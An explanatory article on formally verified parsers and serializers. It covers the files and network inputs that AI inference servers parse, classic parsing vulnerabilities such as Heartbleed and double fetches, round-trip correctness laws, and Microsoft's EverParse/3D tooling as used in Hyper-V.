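# Verified parsers and serializers for model files and network inputs

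## What do AI systems parse, and why are parsers attacked?

A parser is code that turns a sequence of bytes into structured data, or rejects the bytes as invalid. Every program that opens a file or answers a network request contains at least one. A serializer turns structured data into bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialization turns those bytes back into structured data. A format specification defines which byte sequences are valid and what they mean. Engineers often write these specifications in English prose and diagrams, as they did for the header of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic.

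Parsers matter for security because they are the first code to process untrusted input. *Parsers* (Wallach, 2025), a keynote from the US defence research agency DARPA, placed them at the outer edge of every program's attack surface, the parts that an attacker can reach. C and C++, the languages of much low-level software, do not automatically stop a parser from reading or writing outside the memory it was given. Most other languages guarantee that this cannot happen, a property called memory safety. Formal verification goes further by using a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

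A verified parser comes with a proof that it accepts exactly the inputs its format specification allows and does so without memory errors. Windows and Microsoft's Azure cloud began using verified parsers generated by a tool called EverParse in 2019, according to Ramananandro's *EverParse*. The software that loads and runs AI models still relies mostly on hand-written parsers.

### From download to answer

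A company that wants to run an open language model on its own machines might choose one from the Hugging Face Hub, a public site with more than a million checkpoints for the Transformers library alone, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers*. The company then starts an inference server, which is software that runs a model and answers requests over a network. Before the first request arrives, a server such as vLLM reads a configuration file, a tokenizer and the model's weights. All of these files come from whoever uploaded the model, or from anyone who has since gained write access to them.

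Most of the download is the checkpoint, the file or files that store the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers splits a checkpoint of more than 50 gigabytes into several files and adds an index that maps each set of weights to its file. The index is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and must also be parsed. Older checkpoints use pickle, Python's serialization format, whose files can call functions as they load. Newer ones use safetensors, a data-only format with a length field, a JSON header and then the raw numbers. vLLM looks for safetensors first and falls back to the older PyTorch format if the repository has none, so the uploader controls both the contents of the files and which parser reads them.

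The configuration file, config.json, records settings such as the number of layers and the model type, which the library uses to choose the Python class to build. But *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) shows how the auto_map field can point to Python files in the repository instead. If the engineer has set the trust_remote_code option, the library downloads and runs those files. Hugging Face recommends fixing such a model to a specific revision, since the uploader could change the code after somebody has reviewed it.

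AI systems also parse a tokenizer file and a chat template. The tokenizer file lists and numbers the fragments of text, called tokens, that the model works with. The chat template arranges a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model continues. Each model needs its own template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models built on the same Mistral-7B base that mark the user's turn differently. Templates are written in Jinja, a templating language that allows Python-like code, as Hugging Face's *Template writing* explains, so a chat template is a small program. The uploader writes it and the user supplies the messages it runs on, so two strangers influence what it does.

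Once the server is running, requests arrive as JSON over the network, and the client controls every byte of them. An operator can require a key from clients, but vLLM's own guide, *Security*, lists many addresses on the server that work without one, including one that gives access to the same inference functions as the protected addresses. Unless the operator puts a filter in front of the server, anyone who can reach it can send bytes to the parsers behind those unprotected addresses.

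A request may also carry an image, a recording or a video, or a link to one. If it carries a link, the server fetches the file, and whoever runs the linked site controls the bytes. Media files are compressed, so a small one can unpack into gigabytes, and vLLM limits both the download and the decoded result. One of these limits guards against forged headers. A program can calculate a recording's length by dividing the number of audio frames by the sample rate in the header, so an absurdly high rate makes a huge recording look short. Clients can also send ready-made arrays of numbers in place of text or media. An array that stores only its non-zero entries also declares its full shape, so a few hundred bytes can describe an array that takes up hundreds of gigabytes when filled in.

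The last kind of input, which users never see, is the intermediate results that machines pass to one another when a large model runs on several of them, as large models often do. Only the operator's own machines are supposed to send these messages, and the vLLM guide calls the channels "insecure by default" and tells operators to keep them on an isolated network. That isolation can fail without the operator noticing. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a vLLM channel meant for a private network. The underlying PyTorch library listened on every network interface, whatever address the operator had given, and vLLM passed what clients sent straight to pickle. PyTorch's developers considered the listening behaviour intentional, and vLLM's developers worked around it. vLLM also trusts the server's cache directories and loads their contents without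 a cryptographic integrity check.

### A length that nobody checked

Many binary formats store the size of an item just before the item. Suppose a format stores a layer's name as a four-byte length followed by that many letters. The name "embed" then takes nine bytes, four for the number 5 and five for the letters. A C program loads the nine bytes into a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for them. The program reads the length and copies that many bytes, starting just after the length field.

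If an attacker changes the length to 5,000 and leaves the rest of the file alone, the program copies the five letters and the next 4,995 bytes of memory, which might hold a password or part of another customer's prompt. If the program later prints the layer's name in an error message, the attacker can read those bytes.

A parser can prevent this by checking that the length is at most 9 minus 4, where 9 is the size of the buffer. The more obvious check, that 4 plus the length is at most 9, is unsafe because many programs add in 32 bits, where the largest number is 4,294,967,295 and the next one wraps around to zero. If an attacker declares that largest number as the length, the sum is 3 and the check passes.

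Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was almost exactly this mistake. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) traces it to two length fields that the code never compared, one for an outer record and one for the message inside. An attacker could declare an inner length of 65,535 in a message only four bytes long, and OpenSSL would reply with 65,535 bytes from its memory. The paper also describes a related 2002 flaw in OpenSSH, a remote login program, where a sum of lengths overflowed much as in the invented example.

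Bugs of this kind can survive for a long time in code that many people read. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) cites a bounds check that Linux developers added in 2019 to a file that had been in the kernel for some 20 years. New bugs keep turning up too. Wallach reported 37 confirmed bugs in the code for two protocols in Open5GS, a widely used open-source core for 5G networks, and attributed them to missing validity checks on message fields, such as lengths.

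The share of all security flaws that begin in a parser is much less certain. Ramananandro attributes 80% to parsing and input validation failures together, crediting the figure to DARPA and to MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses. Wallach, at DARPA, says hand-written parsers in C and C++ "allegedly" account for 80%. These claims differ and neither is backed by a count, so the figure is probably little more than an impression shared by people in the field.

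A memory-safe language would have stopped Heartbleed, because reading past the end of an array fails in such a language. But it would not have made the parser correct, and programs make security decisions based on what a parser returns, so a wrong result can do damage even when every memory access is valid. Ramananandro adds that even in Rust, a language designed for memory safety, bad input can still make a program halt. If the program is a server with many users, halting it causes an outage.

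### The language-theoretic argument

Missing checks are so common that some researchers look for the cause in how parsers are written rather than in individual carelessness. Their approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec, and *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) is an early statement of it. In the theory of computation, a language is a set of sequences. A program's valid inputs form such a set, and the parser's task is to recognise it, which means accepting every member and rejecting everything else. A hand-written parser tends to recognise a slightly different set from the one the rest of the program assumes, and attackers exploit the difference.

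Bratus and colleagues blame part of this on what they call the shotgun parser, in which checks are scattered through the program and the main logic uses pieces of the input before the whole has been validated. They propose instead that a single component check the entire input against a precise grammar. Other code would see the result only after that component accepts the input, and should not rely on any property of the input that the component cannot check.

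The difficulty of parsing also depends on the format. In the simplest formats, records follow one another and each can be checked alone. JSON is harder because objects can be nested to any depth, so a checker has to keep track of where it is in the nesting. Formats in which the validity of one field depends on another field elsewhere are harder still. For example, nested lengths must all agree with each other and with the size of the whole message, and the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of fields. According to an abstract from the 2021 LangSec Workshop, formats with length prefixes fall outside the context-free languages, the class that most standard parsing tools handle, so the usual tools seem useless to programmers, who then write the parser by hand.

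Serializers need the same discipline as parsers. Many programs build a database query by joining fixed text and user input. If the input contains a quotation mark, the database may treat part of it as a command. Bratus and colleagues address this with a component that generates all output from a grammar, so that a special character in the data cannot change the structure around it.

After decades of embarrassing failures, programmers came to accept that they should not invent their own encryption. Bratus and colleagues argue at the end of their article that "rolling your own parser is just as bad or worse", because an attacker's bytes reach the parser before they reach the cryptography, and a flaw in the parser can give the attacker control of the whole system. Heartbleed supports their argument well, since the flaw was in a cryptographic library but had nothing to do with its cryptography.

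The comparison is imperfect because a handful of good encryption libraries can serve nearly everyone, while every format needs its own parser. The article concedes that no single library could fix input handling for all programs, but programmers can share tools that generate parsers from specifications. Such tools have a mixed record. ASN.1, a notation from the 1980s for describing messages, came with code generators and was supposed to solve the problem, yet Bratus and colleagues found 95 catalogued vulnerabilities related to it in a simple keyword search. Complicated encoding rules and faulty generators had brought the old problems back. A generator helps only if the parsers it produces are correct, which a proof can help establish.

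### Three questions to keep apart

Some input formats hold data, and others hold programs. A JSON file describes values, while a chat template, a pickle file or a Python file named in config.json holds instructions. Checking that instructions are well formed reveals very little about what they will do. Bratus and colleagues give the example of the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program that emptied its account was valid and passed input validation. A better parser would not have caught it, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding what arbitrary programs will do.

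Whether the code reads the format correctly is a separate question, and a proof about a parser can settle it. Heartbleed was a failure of this kind, in which code read its input incorrectly. The proof requires a specification precise enough to determine whether the code is correct. Wallach, who has spent years teaching students to write JSON parsers, points out that JSON does not define what should happen when the same key appears twice in one object. Two programs can therefore handle that case differently and both claim to be correct.

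A correct parser does not ensure that the content it accepts is harmless. A valid safetensors file can contain weights that someone trained to produce insecure code. An image link can be a well-formed address inside the operator's private network, and the server will fetch it on the attacker's behalf. *Strings Considered Harmful* (Poll, 2018) describes flaws in which one system parses input correctly but forwards it to another, which parses it in an unexpected way. A valid request can also use too many resources. Under vLLM's default settings, a client may ask for up to 16,384 separate answers to a single prompt, which may exhaust the server's memory; the guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for servers open to the public.

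## What does it mean to prove a parser correct?

Proving a parser correct requires a mathematical specification of its format. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) write this specification as a function p that takes a sequence of bytes and either fails or returns a pair (v, n), where v is the value the bytes represent and n is the number of bytes consumed. For example, if the format is a single two-byte number with the more significant byte first, then given the bytes 01 00 07 (in hexadecimal, like all bytes below), p returns (256, 2) and leaves one byte over. A serializer s converts values to bytes, so s(256) is 01 00.

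These two functions define the format and never have to run. Separate code does the actual parsing and serializing, working on a real buffer and avoiding copying data where it can, and the proof relates this code to the definition. *Vest* (Cai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of verified parsers and serializers for Rust. In Vest, the running parser must succeed with the same value and count when p succeeds, and must fail when p fails. The condition on running serializers is weaker because a real buffer can be too small. If the code reports success, it must have written exactly s(v) at the requested position and left the rest of the buffer unchanged.

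The split makes the proofs easier because people can prove facts about the format using p and s alone, without reasoning about memory, and those facts also hold for the program. No proof can show that p describes the format its designers had in mind, which is a problem for whoever writes the specification.

### Two round-trip laws

A source file in the library, Vest's *properties.rs*, contains two laws that every component must satisfy. One begins with a value:

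p(s(v)) = (v, length of s(v)), for every well-formed value v.

If a program serializes a value and parses the result, it gets the same value back and consumes every byte that the serializer wrote. The other law begins with bytes:

If p(b) = (v, n), then s(v) = the first n bytes of b.

A parser p and a serializer s have the "value round trip" property if serializing any value with s and parsing the result with p returns the original value. They have the "byte round trip" property if, whenever p parses some bytes, serializing the resulting value with s returns the bytes p consumed. When both properties hold, p can consume exactly the byte sequences that s can write.

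The value round trip implies that two different values never share an encoding. If s(v) and s(w) were the same bytes, p would have to return both v and w for those bytes, so v and w must be equal. *Comparse*, by Wallez, Protzenko and Bhargavan, calls this property non-ambiguity and describes an attack on a protocol that lacks it. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to authenticate each other, one encrypted message holds a random number and a name, and another holds two random numbers. Nothing in the bytes distinguishes a name from a random number, so an attacker can replay the message with two numbers as if it were the one with a name. The protocol needs a distinct label in each message. A better implementation would not help, since both readings are legitimate.

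The byte round trip gives non-malleability, which means that each value has only one valid encoding. Suppose p(b) = (v, n) and p(c) = (v, m). By the round-trip law, s(v) equals both the first n bytes of b and the first m bytes of c. Since s is a function, it has only one output for v, so n = m and the two inputs agree on every byte that p consumed.

Non-malleability matters most when a program hashes or signs bytes but acts on the values inside them. Bitcoin identifies a transaction by a hash of its bytes, and its early rules allowed several encodings of the same signature. An attacker could re-encode the signature so that a payment went through under a different identifier and appeared to have failed under the original one. Ramananandro cites a forensic study of February 2014 that found 300,000 bitcoins in transactions confirmed under changed identifiers. The exchange Mt. Gox blamed such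 attacks for the loss of more than 850,000 bitcoins, though others heavily dispute this. A non-malleable parser would have removed only part of the problem, because Bitcoin's signature scheme also lets anyone turn one valid signature into another, which a parser would correctly treat as a different value.

### Formats with several encodings

JSON cannot satisfy the byte round trip. The texts {"a":1} and {"a": 1} differ by one space but represent the same object, so a parser returns the same value v for both. The law would then require s(v) to be both seven and eight bytes long.

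The value round trip can still hold when a JSON parser discards optional spaces. If the serializer never writes those spaces, the parser recovers every value from its output. A program can then parse any valid JSON text, serialize the value and parse it again without changing the value, although the bytes may change. A parser could also preserve the byte round trip by returning the spaces as part of the value, but then two texts with the same meaning would give different values, and the rest of the program would have to handle the difference.

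In *NARCISSUS*, Delaware, Suriyakarn and colleagues (2018) handle such formats by defining each as a relation, in which one value may correspond to many byte sequences. Their example is a sensor message with eight unused bits. The serializer always writes zeros there, but the format allows any bits, so a correct parser must accept all 256 possibilities. Ramananandro and colleagues take the opposite approach with CBOR, a binary format for JSON-like data. They prove non-malleability only for its deterministic subset, which aims to give each value a single encoding.

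The extra encodings are harmless to a program that only reads settings from a JSON file. They become a problem if a program compares hashes of JSON files to decide whether two configurations are the same.

### Which bugs does each guarantee exclude?

The round-trip laws apply to pure functions on bytes that never change. Running code can go wrong in other ways, so verified parsers come with several further guarantees. One mistake often breaks more than one of these guarantees, but each rules out some bug that the others would let through.

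Memory safety rules out reads past the end of the buffer, which can happen even in a parser that always gives the right answer. For example, a parser might look for the zero byte at the end of a name and read each byte before checking whether it has passed the end of the buffer. If the zero is missing, the parser reads one byte too far, detects the overrun and rejects the input. Rejecting it is correct, but the extra read can crash the program if it isn't allowed to access that memory.

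A parser that stays inside its buffer and correctly accepts or rejects each message can still make arithmetic errors. For example, a valid message might hold a list of 1,073,741,824 one-byte entries, and the parser might calculate how much memory the caller needs to store each entry in four bytes. The result is 4,294,967,296, which wraps around to zero in 32 bits, so the caller reserves no memory and then starts writing. A proof that no calculation wraps around rules out this error, as well as the similar one in subtraction, where 3 minus 5 becomes 4,294,967,294. Swamy and colleagues' tool rejects a format description that subtracts one field from another unless an earlier check ensures that the result cannot be negative.

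Termination must be proved separately, because a parser that runs forever never returns a wrong result. A parser that reads list elements until the input runs out will loop forever if an element can be zero bytes long. Ramananandro's list parser avoids this by failing as soon as an element consumes nothing. Vest guarantees that its parsers terminate and never panic (Rust's term for halting on an unexpected error).

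A parser must also reject every invalid input. Suppose a format stores start and end positions, and the start must not exceed the end. A parser that doesn't compare them will accept a start of 9 and an end of 4. It still reads both numbers safely, terminates, and accepts every valid message, but it gives the rest of the program a range with a negative length.

A parser must also accept every valid input. This requirement is easy to overlook because a parser that rejects everything meets all the other requirements so far. For example, the designers of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, expected later versions to add new options, so a receiver should ignore any option it does not recognise. Many implementations treat an unknown value as an error. Ramananandro reports that Google exposed them by making its Chrome browser insert undefined values at random, so a server that rejects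 these values cannot work with Chrome. Such over-strict parsers leak nothing, but they refuse legitimate users and make the protocol hard to extend.

All of these guarantees can fail if the bytes change during parsing. As Puncer Kugler (2023) explains in *Rustproofing Linux (Part 4/4 Shared Memory)*, programs often share memory to avoid copying data. One program may then write to that memory while another reads it. In a double fetch, a parser reads a length from shared memory, checks it, and then reads it again to copy the data. If an attacker changes the length from 5 to 5,000 between the two reads, the parser copies 5,000 bytes even though it checked a length of 5.

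Wang, Krinke and colleagues found 90 double fetches in the Linux kernel, 57 of them in drivers (*How Double-Fetch Situations turn into Double-Fetch Vulnerabilities*). Not every double fetch is exploitable, since the program may check the value again or not use the second read. But Packet Storm's *Linux 4.5 Double Fetch* describes one in a storage driver that could make the kernel access memory out of bounds.

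A program can avoid the problem by copying the input into private memory before parsing it, but copying takes extra time and memory. Swamy and colleagues avoid the copy by requiring a proof that the parser reads each byte at most once. In their model, reading a byte uses up the permission to read it, so nobody can complete a proof for code that reads the same byte twice. The parser may still check whether enough bytes remain, and it keeps a private copy of any small field it will need later, such as a length.

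### How combinators carry proofs

Proving all this from scratch for every format would take far too long. Programmers can instead join combinators, which are small parsers and serializers that have already been proved correct, into larger ones. Cai and colleagues built their library from 10 primitive combinators, such as one for a single byte, and 9 that combine others, such as one that runs two in sequence. They proved each combinator once. Anyone who joins combinators then has to show only that the parts meet certain conditions, which a tool can often check automatically.

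Suppose parser A reads a value and parser B reads another from the bytes that A leaves. The combined parser returns both values and the sum of the two byte counts, and the combined serializer writes A's bytes followed by B's. If the byte round trip holds for A and for B, it holds for the pair with no extra condition, because each serializer reproduces the bytes its parser consumed, and together those are all the bytes the pair consumed.

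The value round trip is harder to prove. The law for A guarantees that A can parse its own serializer's output when nothing follows it, but here B's bytes follow, and A might behave differently. For example, if A reads text up to the end of the input, it will consume B's bytes too. The proof therefore requires A to have what Ramananandro calls the strong prefix property, which means that if A succeeds after consuming some number of bytes, it returns the same result on any input that begins with those bytes.

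When B depends on A's result, the final value must also determine what A read, as it does when a value's type identifies its tag. Suppose A reads one byte, and B consumes nothing and always returns 0. Each is non-malleable on its own, but if the combined parser returns only B's result, all 256 possible bytes produce the value 0.

A combinator that chooses between two formats requires them to be disjoint, meaning that no input fits both. TLS broke this rule with a message that can carry either of two kinds of key-exchange data and has no tag to distinguish them. The receiver is supposed to determine the kind from earlier messages, but researchers found a practical attack in which it interpreted one kind as the other. When a format repeats until the end of the input, Vest requires each element to have the prefix property and consume at least one byte, which also prevents the endless loop.

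A length field can compensate for a parser that lacks the prefix property. If a combinator passes the inner parser exactly the number of bytes the length field declares, and requires the parser to consume all of them, later bytes cannot affect the result. Even a parser that reads to the end of its input can then be used in the middle of a message.

### A worked example

Cai and colleagues illustrate their library with a message that has a one-byte tag, a two-byte length and a payload of that length. Suppose tag 1 means that the payload is text, tag 2 means that it is a two-byte number, and every other tag is invalid. The parser reads the tag, then the length, then takes that many bytes and passes them to the inner parser that the tag selects.

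Two versions are possible. A prefix parser accepts a message at the start of the input and reports how much it consumed. A whole-input parser also requires that nothing be left over, which a programmer can add with a combinator that, like the one Vest calls End, succeeds only at the end of the input. The two versions agree on three of these four inputs:

| Input | Prefix parser | Whole-input parser |
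|---|---|---|
| 01 00 02 48 69 | text "Hi", 5 bytes consumed | text "Hi", 5 bytes consumed |
| 01 00 02 48 | failure | failure |
| 01 00 02 48 69 FF | text "Hi", 5 bytes consumed | failure |
| 02 00 03 00 07 FF | failure | failure |

Given the valid message 01 00 02 48 69, the parser reads tag 1 and length 2, takes the bytes 48 and 69, and returns the text "Hi" with a count of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The serializer writes the tag for text, then the length, which it calculates from the text, and then the two letters. Its output is the same five bytes, so both round trips hold for this message.

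The value round trip covers only well-formed values, which here means texts of at most 65,535 bytes, because two bytes cannot store a larger length. If a program serialized a text of 65,536 bytes and kept only the last two bytes of the length, it would write the length as 00 00. The parser would then return an empty text and leave 65,536 bytes behind. A program that reads one message after another would parse those bytes as new messages, so whoever wrote the text could forge messages. Delaware and colleagues show a similar case with a one-byte count, where their tool could not finish the proof until the user limited the list to fewer than 256 elements.

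The truncated message 01 00 02 48 declares two bytes of payload but contains only one. Both parsers fail before they read past the end. If the byte 69 arrives later, the message becomes valid. The strong prefix property does not rule this out, because it covers only successes. A program that reads from a network therefore has to distinguish an incomplete message from an invalid one, but p as defined here returns the same failure for both.

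Whether a parser should accept the input with a trailing FF depends on the specification. The prefix parser returns "Hi" and a count of 5, which satisfies the byte round trip because the law covers only the bytes that the parser consumed. The whole-input parser rejects the input. Both are correct for their own specifications. A program that receives messages back to back needs the prefix parser, since the FF may begin the next message. A program that expects a single message in a file needs the whole-input parser, or has to compare the count with the file's length itself. If it uses the prefix parser and ignores the count, it accepts any bytes after the message, so many different files decode to "Hi" even though the parser has been proved non-malleable.

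The same choice comes up inside the message. In 02 00 03 00 07 FF, the tag indicates a number and the length is given as three bytes, but the number 7 takes up only two. If the inner parser could leave the FF unread, this message and 02 00 02 00 07 would both mean 7, and the format would be malleable even for a caller who checks the outer count. The payload combinator must therefore require the inner parser to consume exactly three bytes, so it rejects this message.

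Leftover bytes of this kind have let attackers forge digital signatures. In an older but widespread scheme based on RSA, the verifier raises the signature to a small power, often the third, and expects a large number made up almost entirely of fixed padding, followed by a short structure containing a hash of the signed message. The padding leaves a forger almost nothing to vary, but some verifiers ignored any bytes after the structure. A forger could then shorten the padding, move the structure forward and leave the remaining bytes free. The rounded cube root of such a number works as a signature because its cube is wrong only in the bytes the verifier ignores, and computing it requires no private key. Ramananandro reports that the attack has reappeared in dozens of implementations, some through ignored trailing bytes and others through different parsing errors, and that it lets an attacker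 impersonate any server or sign malicious software updates.

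## How does EverParse work, and what did its use in Windows show?

EverParse began as part of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French research institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections, above all TLS. Some of its members had already written a verified TLS implementation. The Project Everest Team (2025) recalls in *Project Everest* that a considerable part of that work went into proofs about parsers and serializers, done by hand for each message. EverParse let the researchers prove the building blocks once and generate the rest.

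The 2019 version of EverParse consists of LowParse, a library of verified combinators, and QuackyDucky, a program that reads the notation internet standards use to describe messages and joins the matching combinators. Ramananandro reports that EverParse covered TLS versions 1.0 through 1.3, 293 data types in all. The generated C parsers for Bitcoin blocks and the contents of RSA signatures were at least as fast as the hand-written ones in Bitcoin Core and the mbedTLS library, respectively.

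QuackyDucky could not describe every format. In the message behind Heartbleed, for example, the length of the padding depends on a field in the surrounding record, but QuackyDucky let a field depend only on other fields in the same structure. Older formats have many such dependencies. The 2019 work was also meant mainly for verified programs, whereas Windows is a huge body of unverified C and C++.

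In 2018 Barry Bond, an engineer on the Everest team, suggested using EverParse to protect the Windows kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A Microsoft security team then reviewed past vulnerabilities to find where verified parsers would help most, and chose the network software of Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for running virtual machines. The researchers and the Windows engineers designed a specification language for this work called 3D, short for "dependent data descriptions". Swamy and colleagues call the resulting tool EverParse3D.

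### Describing a format in 3D

A 3D specification looks like a list of C type definitions, but each definition also produces a validator, a C function that checks whether a buffer holds a valid value of that type. C compilers often insert unused bytes between fields to align them in memory. 3D adds none unless the author asks for them, so a one-byte field followed by a four-byte field takes up five bytes.

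The message from the previous section, with a one-byte tag, a two-byte length and a payload of text or a number, might look like this in 3D:

```
casetype _PAYLOAD(UINT8 Tag, UINT16BE Length) {
  switch (Tag) {
    case 1: UINT8 Text[:byte-size Length];
    case 2: UINT16BE Number;
}} PAYLOAD;

typedef struct _MESSAGE {
  UINT8 Tag;
  UINT16BE Length { Tag == 1 || Length == 2 };
  PAYLOAD(Tag, Length) Payload;
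} MESSAGE;
```

The condition in braces after Length is a refinement, which restricts the values a field may take. This one allows any length for text but only 2 for a number, so the validator rejects the earlier example of a number with a length of 3. Length is a dependent field because its valid values depend on an earlier field.

The payload is a tagged union, called a casetype in 3D. An earlier value, the tag, determines which of several formats the payload has. A C union does not record which format its bytes hold, so a programmer who guesses wrong will misread them. In 3D, the validator uses the tag to select the case and fails if no case matches.

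The text is an array whose size the author gives in bytes. With one-byte letters, this equals the number of elements, but with four-byte numbers, a size of 8 means two elements, and a size of 10 is invalid because the last element would be incomplete. Sizes in bytes are most useful when elements differ in length, because the count alone then doesn't determine the size.

A validator built from these features returns only true or false. The program still has to find the fields it wants, and if it calculates their positions itself, it can make the mistakes the validator was supposed to prevent. 3D therefore lets the author attach a small piece of code, called an action, to a field. The action runs once the validator has accepted that field. It might copy the number into a variable the caller supplied, or store a pointer to the start of the text. Engineers typically use actions for the variable-length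 parts of a message. They read the fixed-length parts by treating the validated bytes as an ordinary C structure.

3D has no recursion, so it cannot describe data nested to arbitrary depth, as in JSON. Swamy and colleagues had not needed recursion for network packets, and the Windows network team discourages it in parsers because an attacker could nest a message deeply enough to exhaust the call stack. The 2022 tool also does not generate serializers, although the library it is built on includes verified ones.

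### A TCP header, field by field

Swamy and colleagues use the TCP header as their main example. The header has 20 bytes of fixed fields and then a variable number of options, and the data follows it. A four-bit field called DataOffset gives the number of four-byte words from the start of the header to the data. Its largest value is 15, so a header can be at most 60 bytes long.

The header does not contain the length of the whole segment (TCP's name for a packet), so the caller passes it to the validator as a parameter, SegmentLength. The refinement on DataOffset is then:

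20 ≤ DataOffset × 4 ≤ SegmentLength

For a segment of 40 bytes, the check works out as follows:

| DataOffset | Header length | Left for options | Left for data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 bytes | −4 bytes | 24 bytes | rejected |
| 5 | 20 bytes | none | 20 bytes | passes |
| 8 | 32 bytes | 12 bytes | 8 bytes | passes |
| 15 | 60 bytes | 40 bytes | −20 bytes | rejected |

If an attacker sets DataOffset to 15 in a 40-byte segment, the header would be 60 bytes long, so the validator rejects the segment before reading any options. A C program without this check would try to read 40 bytes of options where only 20 remain, and would read 20 bytes past the end of the segment. It might also calculate the length of the data as 40 minus 60, which wraps around to 4,294,967,276 in 32 bits.

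If the specification leaves out either half of the condition, EverParse rejects the subtractions that give the size of the options (DataOffset × 4 − 20) and of the data (SegmentLength − DataOffset × 4).

Suppose DataOffset is 8, which leaves 12 bytes for options. Each option starts with a kind byte, which selects a case in a tagged union. A timestamp option takes ten bytes, made up of the kind byte, a length byte that must be 10, and two four-byte numbers. A kind byte of zero marks the end of the list, and the specification requires every byte from there to the data to be zero as well. So a timestamp followed by two zero bytes fills the 12 bytes exactly and passes.

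After the validator accepts the second number in the timestamp, an action copies both numbers into the caller's structure and sets a flag to record that a timestamp was present. Another action stores a pointer to the first byte of data. The caller gets everything it needs from one call and does no pointer arithmetic. In Linux, the code for this job was written by hand and lacked a bounds check for about 20 years.

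One part of the header can also pass values to another. In a version of the specification that Ramananandro presented in a 2025 talk, the header passes the SYN flag, which opens a connection, to each option as a parameter. The option that announces a maximum segment size is valid only if that flag is set.

### From description to C code

EverParse first translates the 3D specification into F*, a programming language in which types can carry mathematical conditions, such as "a number of at most 40". Checking a program's types can therefore amount to proving a theorem about it. F* passes most of these proofs to Z3, an automatic solver, and the engineer who wrote the specification doesn't have to write any. To prove that SegmentLength − DataOffset × 4 is never negative, Z3 searches for values that satisfy all the earlier checks and still make the result negative. If it proves there are none,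 F* accepts the specification. If it finds some, or stops without an answer, F* reports an error and produces no code.

QuackyDucky had generated a long F* program for each format, and F* took a long time to check it. For 3D, the researchers wrote a single interpreter and proved it correct for every well-formed specification. The interpreter goes through a specification and the input bytes together. For example, if the specification begins with a pair whose first part is a four-byte number, the interpreter checks that four bytes remain before validating the second part.

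An interpreter would be far too slow for a network switch because it would work through the same specification again for every packet. But the specification is fixed when Microsoft builds Windows, so F* can carry out in advance every step that depends only on the specification and keep the steps that need the packet. For a pair of four-byte numbers, the remaining code checks for four bytes, returns an error if they are missing, and then checks for four more. In 1971, Yoshihiko Futamura described how this technique, called partial evaluation, can turn an interpreter into a compiler. Since the interpreter is already proved correct, F* does not need a new correctness proof for each format.

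Finally, a tool called KaRaMeL translates the specialised code into C. The proof holds for the running program only if these tools and the C compiler work correctly. The result is ordinary C with comments, readable names and one function per type definition, so a reviewer can compare it with the specification piece by piece. In the sample that Ramananandro showed, the code tests whether 4 is at most the input length minus the current position before it reads a four-byte field, which is the safe form of the length check from the first section.

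### What the theorem covers

The proof about the interpreter gives each well-formed 3D specification three linked interpretations. One is a type T, the set of values that the format can represent. The next is a parser p, a pure function of the kind described in the previous section, whose values belong to T. The last is the validator v, the code that becomes C. The theorem relates what v does to what p would have returned for the same bytes:

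If v succeeds, then p succeeds and consumes the same number of bytes.

If v fails, and no action caused the failure, then p fails.

F* also proves that v allocates no memory on the heap, reads each input byte at most once, and writes only to the variables the caller supplied for results. According to Project Everest's *3d* manual, the project's parsers lack secret independence, a guarantee that its cryptographic code has. An attacker who measures how long a validator runs might therefore learn something about the bytes it read. This matters little if the attacker wrote the packet, but more if the packet is confidential.

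The theorem requires p to be non-malleable, even for formats with arbitrary padding. Padding counts as part of the value in T, but a program may receive only the fields copied by actions. Two inputs that differ only in their padding then give the program equal fields, even though their bytes differ.

The guarantee is weakest for actions. F* proves that an action accesses memory safely, writes only where it is allowed to and causes no double fetch, but not that it stores the right values. If the TCP specification mixed up the two timestamp numbers, every proof would still succeed and the caller would receive two valid numbers, swapped.

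An action can also reject a message, so the theorem makes an exception for failures that actions cause. Engineers used such an action for one message in the Windows specification that contains two adjacent arrays. Each entry in the first array has its own entries in the second, and records how many there are and where they start. The length of the second array is therefore the sum of the counts in the first.

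Suppose entries take 16 bytes in the first array and 8 in the second, and the first array has two entries with counts of 2 and 1. The second array must then have three entries. Each position is measured from the start of the entry that contains it, so the position stored in the first entry must be 32, the size of the first array. The second entry starts at byte 16, and its part of the second array starts at byte 48, after the two 8-byte entries that belong to the first. The position stored in the second entry must therefore be 48 − 16, which is also 32.

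The actions check all this in one pass. They add up the counts while the validator reads the first array, reaching 3, and compare each position with the expected one. They then subtract 1 for every entry in the second array and reject the message unless the total ends at zero. None of these checks are in p, which describes only two arrays of the right overall size. If the engineers had made a mistake in the sum, the validator would still be memory-safe, but it might accept messages with inconsistent counts or reject valid ones. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and were considering a way to prove such checks. Every other action in their Windows specification only copies data, so reviewers had to examine one piece of unproved checking logic and many simple assignments.

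### The virtual switch

Hyper-V runs several virtual machines, called guests, on one physical computer, the host. In Azure, the guests on a host may belong to unrelated customers. The guests share the host's network card, and a component called the virtual switch passes packets between the card and the guests. According to Akamai, the switch consists of a driver called netvsc in each guest and another called vmswitch in the host, which exchange messages over a channel called VMBus.

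The host cannot trust these messages, because anyone can rent a virtual machine and replace the software inside it. The host runs vmswitch in its kernel. Rabet's *Hardening Hyper-V Through Offensive Security Research* (2018) reports that the kernel has no sandbox, so an attacker who takes over vmswitch can reach the host and every other guest on it. Even a crash in vmswitch takes down the host and all its guests. STAR Labs' *Windows Hyper-V* (2018) describes a flaw that let a privileged user of one guest crash the host because the switch failed to validate input properly.

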